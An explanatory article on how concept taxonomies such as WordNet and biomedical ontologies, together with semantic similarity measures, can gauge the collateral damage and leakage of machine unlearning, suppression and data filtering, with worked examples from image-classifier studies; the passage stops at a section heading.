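# Using concept taxonomies to measure how narrowly unlearning and suppression act

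## What is a narrow removal, and what does a taxonomy add?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose one chosen body of knowledge and keep everything else. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers wondered whether they could remove the influence of such data from a model without costly full retraining. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces how the aims later widened to include copyright and safety, and how the targets grew from single records to whole topics.

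A removal is narrow when it changes its target and nothing else. Researchers call this specificity, or in some papers locality. Specificity is hard to judge when the target is a topic, because what a model has learned about dogs overlaps with what it has learned about wolves, pets and veterinary medicine. A concept taxonomy, which is a hierarchy where each concept is a kind of the one above it, lets researchers set the boundaries beforehand and then test the model on concepts increasingly far from the target.

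### Unlearning, suppression and filtering

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the model no longer has or no longer shows certain knowledge. Under the strict definition, which comes from privacy work, unlearning a subset F of a training set D succeeds if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for this case and call most work on unwanted knowledge something else, such as suppression, editing or alignment. Common usage is looser, and for concepts it more or less has to be, because nobody can list every example from which a model learned what a dog is, so there is no clearly defined F to delete.

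In practice most methods train the model a little further. The crudest, gradient ascent, raises the model's error on the unwanted examples and often hurts much else. Later methods minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, CUT, for removing hazardous knowledge. CUT first compares the model's internal activations under two prompts, one telling it that it is an expert in a topic and one telling it that it is a novice. The difference gives a direction from expert to novice. The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text along that direction, while the retain term penalises any drift from the original activations on ordinary text. The constant α sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term.

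Suppression leaves the weights alone and blocks a concept while the model runs. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a system of this kind, ARIA. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. A simple detector reads those features as the model writes. If the score reaches a threshold, the system answers "I don't know"; otherwise the original model carries on untouched. Other methods force selected features to large negative values. *CRISP* (2025) notes the drawback: the underlying knowledge stays in the model, which limits the protection once a developer publishes the weights. (Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" more widely, for any method aimed at outputs, including some that do change weights.)

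Filtering acts earlier, on the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. Their pipeline keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist and sends the others to a classifier, which keeps or rejects each one based on its content. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. The resulting models lacked the removed knowledge but could still use it when a prompt supplied it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave every document a harmfulness score and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmless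 text along with the harmful.

All three are removal interventions, meaning changes intended to remove a concept or a body of knowledge from a model's behaviour. They differ a good deal in how permanent they are, but the same test of narrowness applies to all of them.

### Collateral damage and leakage

An intervention can affect too much of a model's knowledge or too little. Collateral damage is a loss of performance on knowledge that the developer meant to keep. Leakage occurs when the target knowledge still appears under wordings, subclasses or indirect questions that the intervention missed.

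Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call the two failures over-forgetting and under-forgetting. One of their test topics is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a model fails when asked how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, but gives the right figure when the question mentions only "the disaster of January 1986". The fact has leaked, which is under-forgetting. If the model can also no longer give the year of the shuttle's first flight, that is over-forgetting, or collateral damage, because that fact was never part of the target. Collateral damage can also reach facts that share only a word or a phrasing with the target. Peleg and colleagues therefore also ask for the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed, and for Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, phrased in the same way as the question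 about liftoff.

The two failures are not equally easy to test for. The target is a finite list of facts, and testing it is difficult because there are many ways to ask about them. The knowledge to keep is everything else in the model, which no one can list in full. Any measurement of collateral damage therefore uses a sample, and the result depends heavily on where the sample comes from.

How the failures arise depends on the intervention. In ARIA, the detector's false alarms cause all the collateral damage and its misses cause the leakage, provided the refusal itself reveals nothing. A weight change doesn't separate the two failures this way, because the same altered weights process every prompt. With filtering, the first difficulty is deciding what to filter. Bogen and colleagues use "Spiderman" as an example. A developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of the character may leave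 in photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably remove Spiderman along with a large part of the visual world.

### The usual test

The standard evaluation uses two sets of examples or questions, a forget set for what the model should lose and a retain set for what it should keep. A good result is a low score on the forget set and an unchanged score on the retain set. Researchers usually report the retain score as one average. *LACUNA* (2026) adds an explicit third condition, that the forgetting must also hold for paraphrases the method was not given.

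The same two names also refer to training data. The retain term in the loss above needs examples of ordinary text, and these are also called a retain set. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) therefore splits both sets into training and test parts, and notes that earlier studies often trained on the whole of each. If a model still answers the retain questions it was trained on, that is little evidence that it can still answer others.

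The usual pair of tests for removing dangerous knowledge dates from 2024. The test of forgetting is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li, Pan and colleagues, which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The team sorted knowledge into basic science worth preserving, outright hazards, and a band in between. They drew the questions from the middle band, which covers precursors, neighbours and components of the hazards, so that the benchmark could not itself serve as a manual. The questions are a proxy because a model that does badly on them probably also lacks the more dangerous knowledge.

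The size of WMDP varies between sources. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in biology. The maintainers later cut some, explaining in notes copied on Ecosyste.ms that certain biology questions had too little potential for misuse to belong there. The commonly used biology set has 1,273 questions. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, lists 3,668 questions for the whole benchmark on its *WMDP* page, which was revised in February 2026, and scores the benchmark by accuracy.

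The retain side is usually MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020 covering many academic subjects. For example, in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.5 to 56.6. The WMDP result suggests that the target has almost gone. The two-point drop on MMLU is an average, so it could be a small loss across all subjects or a large one in the few that border on the target.

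*BLUR* (2025) similarly argues that the forget and retain questions in existing benchmarks differ so much that a method can look highly effective without having to separate closely related knowledge. Chen and colleagues took a step towards a stricter test by scoring MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately from the others, because they judged this harmless knowledge to be closest to what their filter removes. A taxonomy supplies many such judgements of distance, which Chen and colleagues made by hand for one topic.

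### WordNet and scientific ontologies

Researchers most often use the taxonomy WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton University in 1985. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into synonym sets, or synsets. "Dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris" form one synset, while a word with several meanings appears in several. "Is a" links connect the synsets into a hierarchy. A dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and the chain continues through placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal. All the noun chains end at one top node, "entity". Princeton no longer develops the database, but volunteers maintain an open successor, whose 2025 edition holds about 120,000 synsets.

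WordNet works best for concrete things. Conifer, tree, plant and organism are easy to order from specific to general, but fear and happiness have no obvious place in a deep hierarchy. WordNet also covers everyday vocabulary but little technical language, which is a real limitation when the target is a branch of virology.

Specialists fill part of that gap with ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a particular science. An ontology has "is a" links like WordNet's and adds other relations under strict definitions. In the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, a mitochondrion is an organelle and is also part of the cytoplasm. WordNet records parts too. The two relations have different consequences for a removal. Every terrier is a dog, so a model that has truly lost dogs should also have lost terriers. A tail is part of a dog, but cats have tails too, so also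 losing the concept of a tail would damage much more than the target.

### One small tree

Five harmless concepts are enough to show what the hierarchy contributes. The tree below leaves out most of WordNet's intermediate levels.

```
entity
├── animal
│   ├── dog        (target)
│   │   └── terrier
│   └── cat
└── chair
```

Suppose a developer tries to remove the concept "dog" and then tests four other concepts from the same taxonomy. "Animal" is an ancestor of "dog", a broader concept above it, and "terrier" is a descendant, a narrower concept below it. "Cat" is a sibling because it has the same parent as "dog" in this taxonomy. "Chair" is a distant concept whose only shared ancestor with "dog" is at the top of the tree.

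| Concept | Relation to "dog" | If performance falls | If performance holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrier | descendant | success | leakage |
| cat | sibling | collateral damage | success |
| chair | distant | collateral damage, probably of a general kind | success |
| animal | ancestor | depends on what the developer wanted | depends on what the developer wanted |

Whether a fall in accuracy is desirable depends on the row. "Animal" is the difficult case. Some of its decline is arithmetic. If a tenth of the test photographs of animals show dogs, and the model now fails on all of them, accuracy on "animal" drops by ten points even if accuracy on other animals is unchanged. Developers still have to decide whether that drop is acceptable. One may want the model to keep recognizing a terrier as an animal, since the general category was never the target. Another may want the model to extract no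 information from pictures of dogs.

A hierarchy can't settle that choice, which matters more when the knowledge is dangerous. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should "forget" bomb-making ought to lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry around them, and they treat the answer as a matter of policy. Peleg and colleagues made the choice for their own benchmark by putting facts about the shuttle Challenger that are unrelated to the accident on the retain side. A taxonomy makes the decision explicit, because someone has to write down an expected outcome for the ancestor before the test begins.

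A single average over the retain set can hide where the damage falls. Suppose a retain test gives equal weight to a hundred subjects, one of which is the target's nearest neighbour. If accuracy in that subject falls from 60 per cent to 25 per cent, the level of pure guessing, the overall average drops by 0.35 points. A loss of 0.35 points in every subject would lower the average by the same amount, so the average can't distinguish a model that has lost a whole subject from one that has lost almost nothing in any. Mistakes in sorting the questions also distort the results. If terriers are part of the target but questions about them end up in the retain set, a successful removal is counted as damage. If those questions are in neither the retain set nor the forget set, the test misses any knowledge of terriers that remains.

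The full WordNet is less tidy than the small tree. In WordNet, the wolf is a sibling of the dog because both are canines, while the cat is a feline and shares only the category "carnivore" with the dog, two steps above each. Sibling and distant concept are therefore positions on a longer scale of semantic distance. A researcher can assign each concept a number on that scale and plot the average loss of performance against it to produce a ripple curve.

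## How is distance measured in a taxonomy?

The simplest measure of distance between two concepts is the number of "is a" links on the shortest route between them, going up from one to a shared ancestor and down to the other. Rada, Mili and colleagues (1989) introduced it in *Development and application of a metric on semantic nets*. They applied it to MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical articles, which then had about 15,000 terms in nine levels. It worked surprisingly well, which Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, attribute partly to the subject, because a specialised hierarchy tends to be fairly even. WordNet covers nearly everything and is much less even. Most later measures try to correct for this unevenness by using either a concept's depth in the tree or data on how often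 people use the words.

### Link counts and depth

Magnesium, iron and desk make a convenient example because their WordNet chains appear in *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction* (Bai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether word classes help to train language models. Stanford's online catalogue of objects for simulated robots also gives the full chain above "desk", and the *WordNet* page of CSC, the Finnish computing centre, places iron directly under "metallic element".

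```
entity
└── physical entity
    ├── matter
    │   └── substance
    │       └── chemical element
    │           └── metallic element
    │               ├── magnesium
    │               └── iron
    └── object
        └── whole
            └── artifact
                └── instrumentality
                    └── furnishing
                        └── furniture
                            └── table
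                                └── desk
```

Magnesium and iron are siblings, so the route between them has two links. The route from iron to desk goes up five links to "physical entity" and down eight, for a total of 13.

A raw count gives the thirteenth link as much weight as the first. Leacock and Chodorow (1998) took a logarithm and scaled the count by the depth of the whole taxonomy:

$$\text{sim}_{LC}(a,b) = -\log \frac{\text{len}(a,b)}{2D}$$

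Here len is the length of the shortest route and D is the maximum depth. In practice len has to count the concepts on the route, including both ends, because counting links would give zero for two synonyms and make their similarity infinite. The logarithm makes the first few steps away from a concept matter more than later ones. But it never changes how pairs rank, so it can stretch or squeeze the horizontal axis of a ripple curve but can't reorder the concepts along it.

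It also doesn't fix the main fault of link counting. In his longer 1999 article, *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, Philip Resnik points out that plant and animal are as far apart in WordNet as white oak and red oak. Both pairs are siblings, even though plant and animal together cover most of the living world and the other two are only kinds of oak.

Wu and Palmer (1994), in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, had already proposed a measure that takes depth into account. They were working on machine translation and needed to choose among the many Chinese verbs that can stand for the English "break". If m is the lowest common ancestor of a and b, and depth is the number of links down from the top, their similarity is

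$$\text{sim}_{WP}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(m)}{\text{len}(a,m) + \text{len}(b,m) + 2\,\text{depth}(m)}$$

For magnesium and iron, m is "metallic element", five links below the root, so the similarity is 10/(1 + 1 + 10), or 0.83. For iron and desk, m is "physical entity", one link down, so the similarity is 2/(5 + 8 + 2), or 0.13. By every measure so far, iron is closer to magnesium than to desk. The measures differ for "matter" and "object", which are siblings near the top of the tree.

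| Pair | Links | Leacock–Chodorow | Wu–Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| magnesium, iron | 2 | 3.50 | 0.83 |
| matter, object | 2 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| iron, desk | 13 | 1.28 | 0.13 |

The Leacock–Chodorow column uses base-2 logarithms and sets D to 17, counting the 16 levels that Budanitsky and Hirst give for an older WordNet and the single root they added above them. A deeper edition of WordNet would raise all three scores by the same amount. The Wu–Palmer figures depend on the depth assigned to the top node. Changing that depth from 0 to 1 raises 0.83 to 0.86 and 0.13 to 0.24, so two studies can report different similarities for the same pair in the same tree.

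### Adding word frequencies

Wu–Palmer similarity still assumes that every link at a given depth covers the same amount of meaning. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, stopped counting links altogether and used the frequencies of words in ordinary text. He took the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, and counted every noun towards its own concept and every concept above it. An occurrence of "dime" therefore adds one to dime, coin, cash and so on up the tree. Dividing by the total number of nouns gives p(c), the probability that a noun names an instance of concept c. This can only stay level or rise on the way up, and it reaches 1 at a single top node. The information content of a concept is

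$$IC(c) = -\log p(c)$$

A rare, specific concept has a high information content, and "entity" has none. Resnik then defined the similarity of two concepts as the information content of the most informative ancestor they share:

$$\text{sim}_{R}(a,b) = IC(m)$$

The narrowest category containing both a nickel and a dime is "coin", while for a nickel and a credit card it is "medium of exchange". The second category is broader, so that pair gets a lower similarity score.

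Removing the link count solves the problem of uneven links but makes the measure coarse, because every pair with the same lowest common ancestor gets the same score. *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (Jiang and Conrath, 1997) gives the example of a bicycle, which gets the same similarity score with a fork as with tableware in general. On a ripple curve for "dog", all carnivores outside the dog family would fall at a single point.

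Jiang and Conrath's remedy was to bring the links back and give each its own length. They set the length of a link from parent to child at −log p(child | parent). Every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent, so this probability is p(child)/p(parent) and the length equals IC(child) − IC(parent). When the lengths along the route are added up, the intermediate concepts cancel, leaving

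$$\text{dist}_{JC}(a,b) = IC(a) + IC(b) - 2\,IC(m)$$

Lin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, used the same three quantities as a ratio:

$$\text{sim}_{L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,IC(m)}{IC(a) + IC(b)}$$

He derived it from explicit assumptions, for instance that similarity should grow with what two things share, shrink with their differences, and equal 1 for identical things. Resnik's measure fails the last condition because it makes a concept's similarity to itself depend on how rare the concept is.

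Lin compared hill and coast using WordNet probabilities. A hill is a natural elevation, a coast is a shore, and natural elevations and shores are both geological formations. The probabilities are 0.0000189 for hill, 0.0000216 for coast and 0.00176 for geological formation. With natural logarithms, the information contents are 10.88, 10.74 and 6.34. Resnik's similarity is therefore 6.34, Lin's is 0.59 and the Jiang–Conrath distance is 8.93. The link count is 4, and the Wu–Palmer similarity is 0.60.

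Lin's score is close to Wu and Palmer's because the two formulas have the same form. Lin showed that they coincide if every link in the tree has the same conditional probability, since information content is then depth multiplied by a constant, and the constant cancels. Under the same condition, the Jiang–Conrath distance reduces to a multiple of the link count. The two later measures are thus versions of the older ones in which each link's length comes from corpus statistics rather than from the people who drew the tree.

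### Agreement with human judgement

Researchers usually tested these measures against human ratings. Miller and Charles (1991) asked 38 students to rate 30 pairs of nouns from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (synonyms), and most later work used their list. Resnik repeated the study with ten new raters to see how closely one person's ratings match the average.

| Measure | Correlation with the ratings | Calculated by |
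|---|---|---|
| Link count | 0.66 | Resnik |
| Resnik | 0.79 | Resnik |
| Wu–Palmer | 0.80 | Lin |
| Jiang–Conrath | 0.83 | Jiang and Conrath |
| Lin | 0.83 | Lin |
| A single human rater | 0.90 | Resnik |

The ranking is less reliable than it may seem. Budanitsky and Hirst reran the Leacock–Chodorow, Resnik, Lin and Jiang–Conrath measures, along with one other, on the same pairs and found no statistically significant differences between them. Small choices in how a measure is set up can also change the results a lot. In his 1999 article, Resnik raised the link count's correlation from 0.66 to 0.78 just by joining WordNet's separate noun trees under one artificial root. He had previously scored words in different trees as having no similarity.

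How well each measure matches people's ratings also depends on the mix of pairs tested. Leacock and Chodorow's measure slightly beat Resnik's on the original list. Resnik then drew 100 new pairs at random from frequent nouns. Most of these pairs were unrelated, and the correlations fell to 0.69 for information content, 0.43 for Leacock and Chodorow's measure and 0.41 for the link count. Measures based on links overestimated the similarity of many unrelated pairs. A test of collateral damage looks more like this second list, because most of any taxonomy is far from any one target. This gives some reason to distrust plain link counts in the tail of a ripple curve, although people's ratings are only a stand-in here, and a model's internal representations may not follow the tree at all.

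Budanitsky and Hirst compared the five measures by using them to detect and correct misspellings that form another real word, and Jiang and Conrath's measure did best.

### Known faults

WordNet's links vary widely in how much meaning they cover. Resnik notes that WordNet places "rabbit ears" one link below "television antenna", and "phytoplankton" one link below "living thing". A concept one step from the removal target can therefore be a near-synonym or a very loose relative, depending on the part of the tree. Information content reduces this problem if the corpus is large enough to give sensible frequencies for rare words. A million words is small for that purpose, especially for technical terms.

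Lexicographers have also described some regions much more densely than others. In the plant section of WordNet, Jiang and Conrath note, one parent can have several hundred children. A ripple curve for a flower could then average hundreds of siblings at distance two, while a curve for a piece of furniture would average a handful and be much noisier. Jiang and Conrath's full formula allows for density and depth when it sets the length of a link from parent p to child c:

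$$wt(c,p) = \left(\beta + (1-\beta)\frac{\bar{E}}{E(p)}\right)\left(\frac{d(p)+1}{d(p)}\right)^{\alpha}\big[IC(c) - IC(p)\big]\,T(c,p)$$

E(p) is the number of children of p, Ē is the average number of children across the hierarchy, d(p) is the depth of p, and T is a factor for the type of link. When β is below 1, links to a parent with more children than average are shortened. When α is above 0, links near the top of the hierarchy are lengthened. The short form of their distance given earlier removes these corrections by setting α to 0 and both β and T to 1.

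A concept with several parents has several routes to its neighbours. In the 1995 WordNet, nickel and gold were each classed as both a metal and a chemical element. Both ancestors are equally close to the pair, so counting links gives the same distance through either one, while Resnik's measure uses the one with more information content. Such cases are rare in WordNet but common elsewhere. World Of Taxonomy's *Iron* page lists three positions for iron in MeSH, and iron's distance from another term depends on which position a researcher starts from.

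Words with several senses cause worse errors. "Iron" belongs to six synsets in WordNet, as Bai and colleagues note, and ambiguous words have about three senses on average (Vial, Lecouteux and Schwab, 2019, *Sense Vocabulary Compression through the Semantic Knowledge of WordNet*). The usual rule compares all the senses of two words and keeps the most similar pair. This works well for "doctor" and "nurse", whose medical senses meet under "health professional" and score 8.84, while a doctor of philosophy and a nanny share only "person" and score 2.01. The rule fails badly for "tobacco" and "horse" because "horse" is also old slang for heroin. The two words meet under "narcotic" and score 8.26, higher than tobacco and alcohol at 7.63.

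Researchers measuring a removal can avoid this by choosing synsets instead of words before calculating any distance. The frequencies may still be ambiguous, because Resnik's method counts each "nickel" in the corpus toward both the coin and the metal. The test questions may also be ambiguous, for example if a question about a crane doesn't make clear whether it means the bird or the machine.

These measures are all symmetric, so they don't distinguish broader concepts from narrower ones. This is a limitation only when researchers use them to study removals. In the small tree with the dog and the terrier, "animal" and "terrier" are each one link from the target, "dog", but only "terrier" clearly should be removed with it. Averaging the two would mix leakage with collateral damage, so a ripple curve has to record each concept's direction from the target as well as its distance.

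### Biomedical and chemical ontologies

In both the Gene Ontology and ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest), a term often has several parents, so neither is a simple tree. In the Gene Ontology, for example, the making of hexose sugars is a kind of both hexose metabolism and sugar synthesis. The ontology has three separate branches, for molecular functions, biological processes and parts of the cell, and its relations include "part of" and "regulates". ChEBI classifies substances by structure and uses a further relation, "has role", for what they do. Caffeine, for example, is a purine alkaloid and has the role of a central nervous system stimulant. Other ChEBI relations connect an acid to its conjugate base, or a molecule to its mirror image.

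A researcher has to decide which relations count as steps. If links to a compound's role count, caffeine is close to every other stimulant, even those with very different structures. If only "is a" links count, caffeine's neighbours are compounds with similar structures. Rada and colleagues wrote in 1989 that their measure needed amending for relations such as "cause".

Biologists mostly turned to information content. They usually estimate a term's probability from how often curators attach it to a gene or protein, rather than from word counts in a corpus. In their review *Semantic Similarity in Biomedical Ontologies*, Pesquita, Faria and colleagues (2009) caution against link counting, because terms and links are spread unevenly through these ontologies. They advise choosing a measure to suit the task rather than using one for all purposes. They add that information content is also biased,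 because heavily studied subjects collect more annotations, so their terms look more common and less informative than they would if scientists studied everything equally. The same bias could affect a removal test in biology, where the most heavily studied topics may also be the ones a developer wants to remove.

### Grading mistakes by distance

Computer vision researchers already use tree distance to judge models. The classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are WordNet synsets, so every wrong answer has a position in the hierarchy relative to the right one. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2020) measured the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true class and the predicted class. By this measure, mistaking a dog for a wolf is much less severe than mistaking it for a chair. They found that image classifiers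 had come to make far fewer mistakes over the preceding years, but that the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before. Accuracy did not show this because it counts all wrong answers equally.

Average severity can mislead as well. Suppose a classifier makes ten mistakes of severity 8, and a change to the classifier adds ten more of severity 2. The average falls from 8 to 5 although the classifier has become worse, so average severity needs to appear next to the error rate.

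Averaging scores across levels of the tree is also difficult, because broad concepts are generally easier to satisfy. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023) encountered this problem in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*. They asked an image generator for a picture of a concept and used a classifier to estimate the probability that the picture showed something below that concept in WordNet. For "entity", this probability is always 1 because every class lies below it. Equal drops in the scores for "animal" and "terrier" would therefore not mean equal damage.

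## When an image classifier forgets one class, which others suffer?

Collateral damage is easiest to trace in an image classifier. The model picks one label from a fixed list, so researchers can measure its accuracy on every class before and after removing one, and see which others got worse. For ImageNet, WordNet already shows how closely any two classes are related.

Instead of using a taxonomy, some researchers define the target's neighbours as the classes a model most often confuses with it, and others score how similar the images look. The three definitions overlap but can give different neighbours. For example, a dolphin looks more like a shark than like a bat, but WordNet groups it with the bat because both are mammals.

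### Neighbours by confusion

An early study, *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023), removed the class "Tibetan terrier" from several ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. The method records a model's activations on a small sample of images, finds directions used to represent the unwanted class but mostly not the others, and edits the weights once to suppress those directions.

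They then tracked the five classes that each model had most often mistaken pictures of Tibetan terriers for. ViT-B/16 had labelled about 10 per cent of the pictures as Shih Tzus and about 8 per cent as Lhasa Apsos, its two most common mistakes. VGG11 in the table is an older type of network, and the others are vision transformers of different sizes. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

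| Model | Overall, before | Retained classes, after | Five most confused, before | Five most confused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 54.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 69.6 | 25.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 54.0 |

The five neighbours of the Tibetan terrier lost between 12 and 49 points of accuracy, while overall accuracy never fell by more than about 3 points. In ViT-B/16, the neighbours' 26-point loss accounts for only about 0.13 of the roughly 1.1 points lost on average across 999 classes. Most of the total damage was therefore spread thinly over other classes, possibly including other dogs.

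Kodge and colleagues picked out the classes that the model already had the most difficulty separating from the target, which are the most likely to suffer. They did not compare these with breeds that are equally close in WordNet but easier to tell apart, so this is evidence about the effect of confusion, not of closeness in WordNet. Their method also used only one image from each retained class, which gave each neighbour very little protection.

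Kodge and colleagues tested that protection in a second experiment. They removed "cat" from a ten-class classifier, each time leaving a different one of the other nine classes out of the retained sample. Accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points when dogs were left out, while no other omitted class lost more than 1.7 points. Dogs were also the class the model most often confused with cats, at 8 per cent. Birds came next at 3.1 per cent, but accuracy on birds didn't fall when they were left out.

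### Neighbours in the tree

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, split the retain set by how closely it is related to the forgotten class. They sorted the classes of Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, into ten superclasses with the help of WordNet. They then removed "dog" from the superclass "mammals". The retained mammals form the adjacent set, and everything outside the superclass forms the remote set.

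| Method | Dogs | Other mammals | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.38 | 94.95 | 93.33 |
| Further training on retained images only | 88.33 | 93.65 | 89.19 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.56 | 16.57 | 75.85 |
| SalUn | 5.67 | 55.81 | 73.00 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 37.33 | 89.64 |
| SCRUB | 7.22 | 81.97 | 88.29 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 3.11 | 91.27 | 88.88 |

These are accuracies on test images, in per cent. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the unwanted images, while DELETE and SCRUB use the original model as a teacher for the new one. Plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the other mammals by 78 points and on everything else by 17. SalUn, DELETE and SCRUB also lowered accuracy more on the other mammals than on the remote classes. Further training on retained images lowered it more on the remote classes, but the model still recognized 88 per cent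 of the dogs.

The design of the test causes part of the damage to the other mammals. The models in this experiment name only the superclass, so forgetting dogs means no longer answering "mammal" for pictures of dogs but still doing so for pictures of cats. The simplest way to train a model to stop calling dogs mammals is to make it answer "mammal" less often overall, which lowers accuracy on every other mammal, whether or not it looks like a dog.

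Something similar happened in another of their tests, on photographs of celebrities. The classifier's four labels combined sex with smiling or not smiling, and the target was a subgroup of the unsmiling women. Gradient ascent and DELETE both cut accuracy on the remaining unsmiling women from 89.93 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the other three labels stayed above 91 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the models had evidently stopped giving these pictures their correct label. The Tibetan terrier result does not have this problem because every breed has its own label.

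Cheng and colleagues also removed "aquarium fish" from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. DELETE reduced accuracy on the other four kinds of fish from 80.00 to 2.83 per cent, but accuracy on the 95 remote classes only from 85.33 to 82.09. With SCRUB, accuracy was 54.75 on the other fish and 75.42 on the remote classes. An average over all 99 retained classes would put DELETE ahead, at 78.9 against 74.6, even though it left the classifier almost unable to recognise the other fish.

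### Repairing the neighbours

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose has two stages. The first raises the model's error on the forget set while holding its error on the remote set at the original level. It does so by minimising

$$-L_f + \lambda\,(L_{\text{rem}} - L_{\text{rem}}^{0}) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,(L_{\text{rem}} - L_{\text{rem}}^{0})^2$$

where L_f and L_rem are the errors on the forget and remote sets, L⁰_rem is the remote error before unlearning, and μ is a fixed penalty. The weight λ rises whenever the remote error is above its original level, so nobody has to tune the balance by hand. This stage ignores the adjacent classes, which usually suffer.

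The second stage repairs them. Each training step lowers the error on the adjacent classes, after the method has subtracted any part of the step that would change the other two errors. On its own, this brings back some of the forgotten class. The average error on the forgotten images stays level, but images that resemble the neighbours become easy again while the rest become harder, so accuracy on the target climbs. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole distribution of errors. They sort the errors on the N forgotten images at the end of the first stage (a₁ to a_N) and during the second (b₁ to b_N), and measure the difference as

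$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In the dog experiment, the other mammals ended at 91.27 per cent, which closed about 95 per cent of the gap that gradient ascent had opened. They lost 3.7 points in all, slightly less than the remote classes' 4.5. In the fish experiment, however, the distribution penalty lowered the other fish's score from 87.00 per cent to 78.17.

The repair depends on someone listing the neighbours beforehand. The second stage trains on those classes, and the adjacent score then tests the same classes with new images. The good score is therefore weak evidence about any relative of the target left off the list.

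### Hiding a subclass without changing the weights

Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, try to spare the siblings by suppression. Their system, ERASE, alters the picture before the classifier sees it. For each subclass, they compute in advance an average pattern of pixel changes that raises the model's error. To hide one subclass, ERASE adds the pattern p to the image, scaled to the image's overall brightness:

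$$p = \epsilon_f\,\delta_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_r\,\delta_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term is the target's pattern, and the second is the average pattern of its siblings, with the sign reversed to protect them. Only the two strengths, ε_f and ε_r, need tuning. ERASE adds the pattern only when the model's first answer is in the target's superclass, so it doesn't change pictures that the model correctly places in another superclass.

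On Tiny ImageNet, ERASE cut average accuracy on the target from 83.47 to 14.64 per cent. Accuracy on the siblings fell by about 15 points, to 68.80 per cent, while accuracy on all retained classes fell only to 82.76 per cent. ERASE therefore protects the target's siblings much less well than it protects classes outside the family.

How well kinship predicts damage depends a good deal on the removal method, as some rival methods in the same comparison show. One based on knowledge distillation, which trains the model to imitate teacher models, forgot the target about as well as ERASE did. It left siblings at 70.93 per cent and all retained classes at 71.07, so being a sibling made almost no difference. With ERM-KTP, siblings did slightly better than the average retained class, at 55.53 against 51.02. DELETE again damaged siblings most, leaving them at 9.24 per cent and all retained classes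 at 34.03.

The answer also depends on how finely the researchers group the classes. Chakrabarti and Baranwal sorted the same 200 classes into 40 superclasses, again using WordNet, while Cheng and colleagues had made ten. One of the 40 is "felines", so cats are probably remote from dogs in this study, though they count as close relatives in Cheng and colleagues' study. Chakrabarti and Baranwal warn that a poor grouping can make the task artificially easy. They also acknowledge the usual limit of suppression, that the knowledge stays in the weights.

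### Neighbours by appearance

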